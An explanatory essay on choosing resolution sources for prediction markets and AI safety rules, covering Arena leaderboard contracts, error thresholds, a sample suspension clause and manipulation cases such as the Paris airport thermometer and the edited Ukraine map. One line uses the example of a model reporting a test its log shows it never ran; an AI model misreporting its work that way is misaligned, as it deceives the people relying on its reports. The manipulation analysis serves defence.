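# Choosing trustworthy resolution sources for AI evaluations and incident reports

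## What a resolution source is and what can depend on it

A resolution source is the record people use to decide whether an event counts as having happened when money, a duty or a restriction depends on the answer. Bettors on a football match rely on the league's official result, and holders of inflation-linked bonds rely on a government price index. In artificial intelligence (AI), the record is usually an evaluation result or an incident report. An evaluation result is a system's score on a set of tasks or its place in a ranking, and an incident report is an account of something that went wrong with a system.

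Polymarket, an online exchange where people trade contracts on future events, runs a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Under the terms of *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the market pays people who bet on the company whose model ranks first on Arena, a public leaderboard, at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Arena bases its ranking on votes. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that visitors read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and that a statistical method turns these votes into a strength score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

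The leaderboard is the resolution source here. The resolution rule is the text that specifies which source to read, when and with what settings to read it, and what follows from the reading. The resolver is the person, body or program that applies the rule to the source and declares the outcome. The consequence is what the outcome triggers. In this case it is a payout, but elsewhere it may be a duty to report an incident or a pause in a model's use.

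The market's title is about the best AI model, but its rule is about which model tops the Arena list at one moment. The head of an AI forecasting company argues in Asterisk (2026) that AI experts do not find Arena credible as a measure of the best AI, because it counts votes and does not score performance on tasks. That need not matter to a bettor who read the rule, since everyone agreed to bet on the list, but it would matter to a regulator who used the list to decide which model needs the strictest safeguards.

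### From event to consequence

Six steps lead from an event to its consequence, and each can fail in its own way.

1. An event occurs. The parties may disagree about what would count, as when "best" could mean the most popular model or the most capable one.
2. Someone or something observes it. The observer may be faulty or absent, as when a safety test contains no task that would bring out the dangerous ability.
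3. Someone or something records the observation. A person can enter it wrongly, alter it later or leave it out.
4. Someone publishes the record. Publication can come late or never, or cover only the flattering part.
5. The resolver applies the rule to the published record. The resolver can misread the page or the rule, or have a stake in the answer.
6. The consequence follows. The people who have to act may delay or refuse, and a program may send money that nobody can get back.

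Prediction markets have already failed at several of these steps. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter piece from a16z crypto, a venture fund that invests in blockchain companies, collects some of the best-known cases. More than $6 million was traded on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders could not agree on what the event was. A contract on territorial control in Ukraine depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome, a failure of the record. Another contract depended on the date when a US government website showed the federal shutdown as over. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website changed on 13 November, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

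The two failures need different fixes. A second map would have made the Ukrainian contract harder to manipulate. No second source would have helped much with the Venezuelan contract, where the sources contradicted each other because the parties had never agreed whose count mattered.

It also matters who controls each step. Arena's voters are mostly strangers to the bettors. With an AI incident, the company that runs the system is often the first to observe the harm and the only one to record it, and it decides what to publish. If the consequence is a penalty for the company, it controls steps two to four while having the most to lose from an honest record.

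### False triggers and missed triggers

Whichever step fails, a wrong outcome is either a false trigger, where the consequence follows although the event did not happen, or a missed trigger, where the event happened but the consequence does not follow. The late website caused a missed trigger for the 12 November contract and a false trigger for the 13 November contract.

On a strict reading, the shutdown contract was about the website all along, so the resolver made no mistake. This argument has some force for a bet, because traders could have read the rule before they paid, but it has none for a safety rule, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever the test report shows.

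No source avoids both errors completely, and a choice that reduces one often increases the other. A lower threshold on a safety test catches more dangerous models and also stops more harmless ones. The chooser therefore needs to know which error costs more. Let q be the probability, given what the source shows, that the event really happened. Let F be the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed one. Acting costs (1 − q)F on average and holding back costs qM, so acting is cheaper whenever

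q > F / (F + M).

For a bet, the two possible errors are about equally costly, since either one sends a dollar to the wrong person. The threshold is then one half, so the resolver should declare whichever outcome is more likely. Other rules pause a model's deployment when a test finds a dangerous ability. If leaving such a model in use does 19 times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold for pausing falls to 1/20, or 5%.

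The difference is large enough that the same evidence can justify opposite decisions. Suppose that one model in a hundred has the dangerous ability, and that the test flags 95% of the models that have it and 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 models, the test flags 95 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 95/590, or about 16%, chance of being dangerous. A market on whether the model is dangerous should not pay "yes" on that flag alone, because it would be wrong about five times in six, but the same flag is enough reason to begin the pause.

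These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure F and M so exactly for a real model, but a rough ratio is often enough. The ratio also depends on things the chooser controls, above all how easily someone can undo the consequence. A pause that ends after a three-day retest does far less damage than one with no agreed way to end it, so a quick retest makes a sensitive first trigger more acceptable. A payout is hard to recover once the winners have withdrawn it, which is a reason to wait until the evidence is firm. Bettors lose little by waiting a day, but a model that stays in use during the wait can do the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

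Too many false triggers also make a sensitive rule less effective over time. Staff who have sat through five needless pauses will be tempted to argue against the sixth, and they can then miss the real problem that the rule's owners accepted false triggers to catch.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. In a market, every wrong payout gives the loser a reason to complain. With a safety rule, a developer will protest a needless pause but be content with a missed trigger, and the people at risk may never learn that there was a decision to make. A list of past complaints will therefore make a safety rule seem more prone to needless pauses than it is.

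### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers face an especially pure form of the difficulty in steps two to five. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that can move money without anyone's further approval. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains why such a program cannot look up a football score or a leaderboard. Every computer on the network must be able to repeat the calculation and get the same answer, but a request to an outside website can return a different answer a minute later. Somebody therefore has to supply the fact to the program. Engineers call that reporter an oracle, and the oracle problem is that the contract must trust it.

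Relying on an oracle takes considerable trust. On a blockchain, the participating computers check one another's entries, but *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) points out that an oracle bypasses this check and can insert any data. The same paper distinguishes two failures that look alike from inside the program. An honest, well-built oracle can deliver data that were already wrong at the source, or malfunction, tampering or collusion can corrupt good data on the way. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) instead separates technical faults, such as bugs, from the competing interests of the people who run the oracle. Better engineering helps with bugs but does much less to stop a reporter who profits from a wrong answer.

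*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a sensor that malfunctions and records inaccurate data, and adds that digital systems in general, not just blockchains, share this weakness. Software that shuts off an AI model when a monitoring score crosses a threshold relies on that score, which may be wrong. A committee that reads a developer's test report has much the same problem unless it can rerun the test.

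Kota cites losses of over $400 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 on decentralised finance, the lending and trading programs that run on blockchains. The figure is a poor guide to how often people will attack AI leaderboards, because an attacker can profit almost immediately from a false price in a lending program but usually not from a false ranking. But the attacks do show that some people will manipulate an input they can reach when a large sum depends on it.

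Accurate data are not enough to resolve yes-or-no events. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a study of how Polymarket decides outcomes, stresses that the question, the source and the rule for edge cases must identify the same proposition at every stage. For example, Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, have similar contracts on which model leads the Arena leaderboard, but Kalshi's terms, *TOPMODEL*, fix the reading at 10 a.m., two hours before Polymarket's. If a new model took first place at 11 a.m., both exchanges could read the leaderboard correctly and pay out on different models.

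### Forecasting an event and establishing that it happened

Prediction markets involve two activities that are easily confused, forecasting and resolution. Traders forecast by putting a probability on something that has not happened yet, and the resolver later establishes whether it happened. As Kota observes, the main test of a forecaster is calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time. Resolution is closer to fact-checking, since the resolver has to find evidence about a past event and compare it with stated criteria.

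Even a very confident forecast is therefore not a finding. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a page on the brokerage's trading site, listed a contract at 98 cents that would pay $1 if Claude, Anthropic's model family, topped the Arena leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Traders thought the result nearly certain, but the contract could not be settled until the leaderboard showed the result.

Safety rules can blur this line more easily than markets do. A developer may expect, from tests on a smaller version, that its next model will have some dangerous ability, and may sensibly want to act before that model exists. In that case the rule should name the forecast as the trigger and specify who makes it and how high it must be. Otherwise people will later argue about whether the rule applies once the ability is predicted or only after it is observed.

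A poor source also damages the forecasts. Suppose that traders give an event a probability p, that the source misses a real event with probability m, and that it shows an event that did not happen with probability f. A contract that pays $1 is then worth about

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

before fees. With p at 90% and both error rates at 10%, the price comes to 82 cents. Every trader has behaved sensibly, yet a newspaper that quotes the price as the chance of the event is eight points out. a16z crypto describes the same effect in words: prices become a mix of the outcome's probability and traders' guesses about how the resolution process will rule.

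### What now depends on AI results

Market payouts are the easiest use to document. Kalshi's market for the best AI at the end of the year also relies on Arena, and Lance! reports that traders had exchanged more than $8.7 million on it by 14 August 2026. Asterisk puts trading on the question of which laboratory will have the top model at about $25 million. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* instead pays according to the average coding score on LiveBench, a public benchmark. The contract on Robinhood bars employees of the source organisation from trading, which is sensible because they could know the ranking early or change it.

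Unlike markets, forecasting questions usually put reputation at stake rather than money. Metaculus, a forecasting site without cash bets, asked what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI benchmarks, would be on 31 August 2026, and 109 people answered. Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* depends on the figure that the research institute Epoch AI reports at the end of the year. People use such answers to support public claims about the pace of AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at an earlier survey and concludes that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. If a benchmark score were faulty, the conclusion about benchmarks would be faulty too.

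Safety thresholds, legal reporting duties and insurance can depend on the same kinds of record, with heavier consequences. A developer can commit to restricting a model that passes a certain test. A law can require a company to notify a regulator of a serious incident within a fixed number of days, and an insurer can agree to pay for losses from defined failures of an AI system. The balance between the two errors differs among these uses.

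| Use | Likely source | If the trigger is false | If the trigger is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market payout | Public leaderboard or benchmark | The wrong traders collect | The right traders lose, by about the same amount |
| Forecasting question | Published score or index | Forecasters get credit for an error | Good forecasters look bad |
| Developer's safety threshold | Internal or outside evaluation | Users lose a harmless model for a time | A dangerous model stays in use |
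| Legal reporting duty | Company logs and incident reports | A regulator reads an unnecessary report | A regulator learns of the harm late or never |
| Insurance | Incident report, loss assessment | The insurer pays for a loss outside the policy | The policyholder bears a loss that the policy covers |

Several of these uses can depend on one source, and their stakes add up. Kalshi and Polymarket both use Arena to resolve markets, so a false ranking when both check it could pay a manipulator twice, while costing hardly any more to produce than it might for one market. Someone who picks an established leaderboard for a new purpose inherits the existing incentives to manipulate it and adds another.

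## Writing the rule: event, source, settings, time and fallback

Polymarket has sold versions of its Arena bet since at least August 2025, and each new version closes gaps left by an earlier one. The terms for one day in June 2026 show how such a contract handles settings, ties and an unavailable source. Bets on a government shutdown, an election and the Oscars raise other problems. A drafter's choices come in a rough order, starting with what the rule is about.

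### The event or a publication about it

A rule can depend on an event or on a publication about it. According to a16z crypto, the contract on the end of the US government shutdown depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, and the reason for the site's one-day delay remains unclear. The rule was easy to apply, but a separate deadline for confirmation would have protected the traders who lost money because of the delay. The drafter could have written that the shutdown ends on the day the president signs the funding bill, and that the website or the official record may confirm this up to a week later.

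A May 2026 market on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell bitcoin raised the same difficulty. The company sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, so the answer depends on whether the disclosure also had to meet the deadline. To avoid this argument, a rule needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. The gap should be longer than the source's usual delay. If a publisher normally reports within four days, a two-week gap will catch nearly every real event, and bettors will wait only a little longer for their money.

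A rule that counts from an event depends on someone to supply the event's date. Anyone can see when a web page changed, but only the developer and its evaluator may know when a safety test finished. The rule therefore needs a time-stamped log, preferably one that the developer cannot edit. Even so, a safety duty should rarely start at publication instead, because a developer could then postpone the duty by holding back the report.

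The event also needs a definition that an outsider can check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, recounts a bet on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Polymarket's terms defined an invasion as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured President Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket resolved the bet as "No" because the United States did not seem to be trying to control territory. The definition made the outcome depend on intent. A rule about whether troops hold a town for 24 hours would have been easier to apply. Likewise, "the model reported a test that its log shows it never ran" is easier to check than "the model tried to deceive a user".

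Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 6?* had a better definition of "release". Its terms counted an open beta or an open waiting list for OpenAI's model, but not a closed beta. However, they also allowed any product "recognized as a successor to GPT-4", without specifying whose recognition would count.

### The source and its settings

Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?* resolves to the model ranked first in the "Rank" column of Arena's overall text leaderboard, with style control off, at noon Eastern Time. The style control setting can change which model wins.

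Style control is a statistical adjustment. Visitors to Arena may prefer an answer because it is right or because it is long and neatly laid out, and the ordinary score mixes the two. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena tries to separate them. In the ordinary calculation each model has a strength β, and the chance that a visitor prefers model A to model B is

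σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

so two equally strong models each win half of the time. With style control on, the chance becomes

σ(β_A − β_B + γz),

where z measures how the two answers differ in style and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The first version covered length, headings, bold type and lists. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) get a z of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33. A program then finds the values of β and γ that fit the votes best. Votes that an answer owes to its length are meant to go into γ, whereas the ordinary calculation credits them to the model.

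Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped below most of the leading models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The researchers concede that the adjustment can unfairly penalize a model whose answer is long because it explains its reasoning.

In August 2025 a lot of money depended on the leaderboard's style control setting. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had taken the top spot. But the terms of Polymarket's market for that month, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, called for style control off. With it off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1471 points and GPT-5 had 1462, according to a forum discussion of the essay *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. When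 GPT-5 came out, the market's implied chance of Google winning rose from about 25% to about 80%. The essay interpreted this as a sign that traders expected a new Google model within weeks. A reader pointed out that Google's existing model was still ahead under the setting in the contract. The essay's writer had found the right page but at first thought that GPT-5 led there too.

Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that the market had about $7.5 million in trading and paid out on Google. The style setting very probably decided who led in early August, but it is less clear whether it also decided the final result. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025), a forecasting question that names no style setting, has Google in first place on 30 September, so OpenAI may have lost its lead on the adjusted list before the market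 closed.

Traders could soon choose between the settings. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* and *Which company has top AI model end of December?* both have "Style Control On" in their titles. Leaving style in suits a question about which model people like best, while taking it out suits a question about ability, although the score then still reflects votes and not correct answers.

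By September 2026 the drafters had become more careful. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* (2026) specifies the exact page, the setting "Adjustments: None" and a filter for models. It also excludes any model that has Arena's "AutoEval" mark when the resolver checks, even if that model has a rank. This exclusion gives Arena's staff some power over the outcome, since they decide which models get the mark. The June and September terms also give different web addresses for the leaderboard, which is a reason to identify a source by its publisher and table name as well as its address.

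The list of possible winners is also part of the rule. Under the June terms, nobody can add a model once the market has opened, and any new model counts as "Other". Kalshi sells contracts on named models instead. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) includes a table of past results in which every model Kalshi listed for July, September and October 2026 lost. Polymarket's company contracts paid on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October. A safety rule that lists models by name can also miss new ones, so a developer can escape it by releasing its next model under a new name.

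Finally, a source can keep its name while its contents change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats on 12 May 2026. It corrected for two biases in these votes and warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind over the next month. A bet made in April on a June ranking would therefore have been settled under a different formula. On 12 October, Arena made a larger change to a separate leaderboard for AI agents. It replaced a score for how quickly a model recovers from command-line errors with one for how rarely it makes them, and many models changed position.

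A ranking stays fairly reliable after this sort of change because Arena rescores the models together, but a fixed threshold doesn't, since 70 points on the old scale may mean little on the new one. The drafter can freeze the version and risk the publisher no longer running it, or accept new versions and have someone reset the threshold each time. For a safety rule, it is usually better to freeze the version and set a date by which the rule's owners must review that choice.

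### Time of reading, ties and rounding

A fixed moment such as noon on 20 June is easy to apply, but a model that led all month and lost its lead at 11:55 that day would not count as the leader. Other contracts use the same leaderboard with different timing rules. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* pays if any model reaches a given score at any time before the end of 2026. Polymarket's *Will the next Google Gemini model debut at a score* uses the score at noon on the day after the model's release or, if there is none yet, the first score to appear after that.

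One older contract mixes these approaches. Polymarket promised to pay if a company "has the highest arena score" by 11:59 p.m. on 31 December 2025. "By" works for a threshold, because once a model has reached 1,500 points, a later drop doesn't change that. But a company can lose its lead, so if one led in October and another in December, both could claim to have had the highest score by the deadline. Either "at 11:59 p.m." or "at any time before 11:59 p.m." would have removed the ambiguity.

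For a dangerous ability, "at any time" is normally the right choice, because a lower score in June does not make a model harmless if it could help an attacker in March. However, each extra test adds a chance of a false trigger. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of failing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A rule that depends on repeated readings of a source should therefore fix the number of readings and perhaps require a second run to confirm the first.

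The rule needs a tie-break because ties happen. Li and colleagues mention two models that shared first place on one of Arena's lists. In August 2025 the tie-break was alphabetical order by company name, so Google would have beaten xAI. The June 2026 terms first compare the tied models' Arena scores, then any unrounded values behind the published scores, and use alphabetical order only if the models are still tied. DeFi Rate notes that Kalshi breaks the same tie by number of votes and then by earlier release, so the two exchanges could pay out on different models even if they read the page at the same time.

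Breaking ties alphabetically is arbitrary, but it is acceptable in a bet because everyone can work out the order in advance. It makes no sense in a safety rule, where two models that reach a threshold should both face the restriction. Rounding matters more than ties in a safety rule. A score of 59.6% appears as 60% in a table without decimals, so a rule with a 60% threshold has to specify whether the resolver uses the table or the data behind it. Setting the threshold as a number of solved tasks avoids this problem.

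### Later revisions

Publishers correct their figures, so a rule has to specify which figure counts. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars, which was to resolve when a major news source published the number. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the ceremony, without noting that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid on the first figure, which annoyed traders who had bet on the later, correct one.

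Kalshi's reading was consistent with the literal wording of its terms, and the problem was the word "published". A rule can use the first figure, the figure that is current after a fixed delay, or the publisher's final figure. Final figures are the most accurate, but some publishers never declare a figure final. A delay of a few days is a reasonable compromise for payouts, which are hard to recover. A restriction on a dangerous model can begin with the first figure and end if a correction removes the reason for it.

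### A missing source, or two that disagree

If Arena is down at noon, the June 2026 contract stays open, and the resolver uses the first check after the site returns. If the site closes for good, the market resolves on "another resolution source". The terms don't specify that source, who picks it, or how long an outage must last to count as permanent. The top models are so close together that almost any substitute could give a different winner, so whoever picked the source would in effect decide who gets paid.

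Other Arena contracts remove that discretion. The bet on reaching a given score resolves to "No" if the site closes permanently, and the September 2026 contract resolves to "Other". These outcomes are predictable but have little to do with which model was best, and they give people who hold "No" or "Other" a reason to hope that the site fails. The risk that someone acts on that incentive is small with Arena, since few bettors could close it. It is much larger when a developer runs the test that could restrict its own model. If a missing result counts as "no danger found", the developer gains by not producing one. A safety rule should name a second evaluator in advance and impose the restriction if that evaluator also has no result by a set date.

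The rule needs to say which source takes precedence when two disagree. The standard example is a contract on Venezuela's 2024 election. According to a16z crypto, "official information" made Maduro the winner, while a "consensus of credible reporting" favoured the opposition. Ranking one above the other in the rule would have settled what the contract was about before anyone bought it.

Official information is a sensible first choice for many questions. OpenAI knows best when it has released a model, and it would gain little from a false announcement that anyone could test within minutes. In Venezuela, by contrast, the government was announcing its own victory. An official source should come second when the official has a stake in the answer and outsiders cannot easily check it, as with a developer's report on the safety of its own model.

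### What careful drafting cannot prevent

All this advice assumes that better wording leads to fewer disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They collected 140,582 Polymarket events and found 558 disputed ones, or about 0.4%. They then gave four language models the rules and dates of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, along with twelve worked examples, and asked them to predict which events had been disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

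In practice, a tool like that would be almost useless. The published figures imply that Claude flagged 34% of the disputed events and about 20% of the undisputed ones. If the same rates held across all Polymarket events, of which one in 250 is disputed, only about one warning in 150 would be right.

Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation. The claim about outside events is plausible and fits the shutdown and Venezuela cases, but the test does not support the claim about wording. Polymarket reuses much of its wording from one contract to the next, as the Arena terms show, so the sample probably contains too few very careless rules to show how much wording matters. GPT-4o also scored only 40% on 1,098 cases, which is too far below half to be chance, so the rules or the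 dates must have contained some information about disputes that GPT-4o interpreted backwards.

Still, the result suggests that careful drafting cannot prevent every dispute. A drafter can name a setting or add a second deadline, but nobody reading the Venezuelan contract in advance could have known that the count itself would be in doubt. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about prediction markets generally, where staff constantly work on clearer rules but still cannot cover every situation. The rule therefore also needs someone to decide the cases it does not cover, and enough time for them to do so.

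### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose that a company's safety policy requires it to suspend access "if a leading AI model passes a dangerous-capability test". Almost every word is open to argument. "Leading" depends on a list and a date that the clause does not give. "AI model" could mean the model alone or the product with its filters. "Passes" is worse, because a model that passes a safety test is normally one that turned out to be safe, while here the word seems to mean that the model can do the dangerous thing. There is no named test, no date and no fallback. A usable version might look like this, with invented names and numbers:

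1. This rule covers every model that the company offers to anyone outside its staff, including each new version, whatever its name.
2. The event occurs when a covered model solves 12 or more of the 40 tasks in version 2.1 of the Evaluator's network-intrusion test.
3. The Evaluator runs the model at its highest reasoning setting, with the company's misuse filters off and with the tools and harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and collects its answers) in Annex A. The model has three attempts at each task, and one success is enough.
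4. The source is the signed result file that the Evaluator sends to the company and the regulator on the same day. Summaries and press statements do not count.
5. The Evaluator tests each version before release and every six months afterwards. The company's duty begins when the regulator receives the file, whether or not anyone publishes it.
6. The Evaluator counts whole tasks and does not round. If several models reach 12, the rule applies to all of them.
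7. If the Evaluator corrects a result, the new count replaces the old one from the day the regulator receives it.
8. If the regulator has no file 14 days after a scheduled test, the Second Evaluator runs the same test. If it has no file after another 14 days, the company acts as if the model had solved 12 tasks.
9. If the two evaluators report different counts, the higher one applies until the review panel decides.
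10. When the event occurs, the company suspends outside access to the model within 24 hours. Access resumes when the regulator approves the company's safeguards in writing, or when a correction or the panel's decision brings the count below 12.

The rule no longer includes the word "leading", because a model's rank has no bearing on whether it can break into a network. Clauses 8 and 9 favour suspension, on the assumption that a missed trigger does far more harm than a false one. A bet on the same test would be fairer if it refunded everyone when no result arrived and named one evaluator whose count prevails.

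Suppose the Evaluator finishes a test on Friday 26 March 2027, counts 12 solved tasks and sends the file on Monday. The company must suspend access by Tuesday, even if it had planned to publish the result in June. If the Evaluator finds a marking error on 20 April and corrects the count to 11, access can resume that day. But the rule doesn't clearly cover a customer who trains the model further and raises its count from 9 to 13, because Clause 1 applies to the company's own new versions and the customer's version is arguably not one of them. The drafter can add a sentence about customers, but the review panel will still need the authority to decide other cases the rule doesn't cover.

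## Testing a source against manipulation

A clearly written rule still gives the wrong outcome if someone can alter the source it reads. Before relying on a source, the chooser should ask whether an attack on it would pay. For an attacker who weighs money against risk, it pays when

sG > C + dL.

Here, s is the chance that the attack produces the outcome the attacker wants, and G is the gain from that outcome. C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance that someone catches the attacker, and L is what the attacker then loses. The right-hand side is the cost of manipulation, which includes the risk of being caught as well as the money spent.

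A rule's author can influence all five terms:

- **Chance of success (s).** An altered reading is less likely to work if it has to last for hours or agree with other instruments.
- **Gain (G).** A market can limit how much one person may bet. It can also stop trading before the measurement ends, because a bet against a nearly certain outcome is cheap and pays many times the stake.
- **Cost (C).** A locked enclosure raises the cost of reaching an instrument, and a second signature means that a briber has to pay two people.
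- **Chance of detection (d).** Detailed readings, edit logs and identity checks on bettors all make an attacker easier to find.
- **Loss (L).** The author can't write the criminal law but can hold back a payout for a few days, so that a cheat who is found out in time gets nothing.

The gain has to include everything that depends on the source, even contracts the author had nothing to do with. The test also assumes a calculating attacker, but some people would falsify a reading for a political cause or as a joke, so a source that passes may still be unsafe. A source that fails needs changes before anyone relies on it.

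### The Paris airport thermometer

In early 2026, Polymarket used readings from Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station there. Euronews (2026) reported that the bets depended on a single sensor near the airport's perimeter.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the sensor's reading jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on 6 April, after an afternoon at around 18°C, and that one Polymarket user won $14,000. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed the jump the same evening.

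The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that it happened again on 15 April. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume.

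According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. If each winning share paid $1, the trader paid about half a cent per share. Other traders were therefore almost certain that 18°C would remain the day's high, so a small stake could win a large sum.

These figures give a rough idea of whether an attack would have paid. The payout, including the returned stake, was about $21,500. Suppose that an attacker expected to succeed half of the time and spent $350 on the bet, equipment and travel. Interfering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine in France, as Τα Νέα's *Polymarket* (2026), an article in a Greek newspaper, explains. If the attacker regarded the likely punishment as equivalent to losing $500,000, the attack would pay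 when

0.5 × 21,500 > 350 + 500,000d,

or when the chance of punishment was below about 2%. The success rate, the expenses and the value put on the punishment are guesses, but the expenses hardly matter. Even if they tripled, the limit would stay close to 2%. Cutting the payout to $2,000 would lower it to 0.13%, so a limit on winnings would have done far more than a slightly better fence.

The evidence of tampering is strong, although nobody has proved who did it or how. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police and told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Bubblemaps, a data analysis firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the second jump. Two meteorologists cited by Τα Νέα thought the rises were hard to explain naturally.

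The fall in humidity is limited evidence of tampering, because a natural gust of warm, dry air would cause it just as a heater would. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. The humidity reading mainly suggests that the air around the instruments did get warmer and that the thermometer was not faulty. The readings from the other stations make a gust unlikely.

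The best-known explanation, a battery-powered hairdryer, comes from speculation on internet forums. The evidence linking the bettor to the sensor is circumstantial. NPR reports that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake and that the trader later deleted the account. But a trader watching a live temperature feed might have bought cheap shares as soon as a strange reading appeared, without having touched the sensor. Τα Νέα reports that the purchase came shortly before the second jump, which makes this less likely but doesn't identify the person at the airport.

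The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, ANJ. In August, an AFP report on Boursorama, *Polymarket conteste son interdiction en France*, still described the manipulation as alleged and mentioned no arrest or charge.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at another airport, Le Bourget. Τα Νέα reports that Polymarket did not announce the change or reverse the payouts, and that critics dismissed the move because the bets still depended on one data supplier. The criticism is fair, because Le Bourget's sensor may be harder to reach, but the gain from heating it is the same. Using the median of several stations would have been a larger improvement, as would delaying payment. Infoclimat's members had spotted the first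 jump within hours, but bets paid out again after a similar one nine days later.

The bets also put other people at risk. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the strange readings, told The Straits Times that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. His firm noticed the problem because it certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the airport's weather. An attacker has no reason to consider the danger to a landing aircraft, so the person who chooses the source has to consider it.

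### An insider edits the record

Someone who can alter a source's records can manipulate it without tampering with the measuring instrument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how gamblers in the 1920s offered US weather officials up to $1,000, close to $20,000 in today's money, to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. One betting syndicate in Albany used temperatures from randomly chosen cities. If it drew the city after selling the tickets, this was a good defence against bribery. With 20 cities in the draw, a gambler who had bribed an official in one city would have had only a 5% chance of that city being drawn.

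In the most important recent case, Polymarket used a daily map of the fighting in Ukraine to decide whether Russia had captured the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes the map. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance on 15 November and that the advance vanished after the bet resolved. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the bets at $1.3 million and the highest possible profit at 33,000% of the stake.

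In a statement on 17 November, ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it. The statement does not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft found that ISW removed a researcher's name from its site the next day, and one unnamed person told the magazine that ISW had fired him. ISW has not confirmed this. The public evidence therefore shows that the edit happened, but not who made it or whether that person had bet on the outcome.

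Even the time of the edit is unclear. 404 Media reports that just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, the map began showing the town as captured. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, at least half a day later. A public log of every change would show when the edit was made.

An insider with editing rights is almost certain to succeed and spends almost nothing, so the test simplifies to G > dL. Stronger defenses against outsiders don't help here, so whoever is choosing the source has to look at how the operator supervises its staff. Requiring a second person to approve each change prevents an insider from acting alone, and keeping a log that staff cannot edit makes detection much more likely.

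ISW has since added a note to the map that shows when staff are working on it and another that marks the day's final version. A rule based only on the final version would have excluded the November edit, which ISW says was never part of its assessment for any day. The notes would not stop an insider who could also mark a false map as final.

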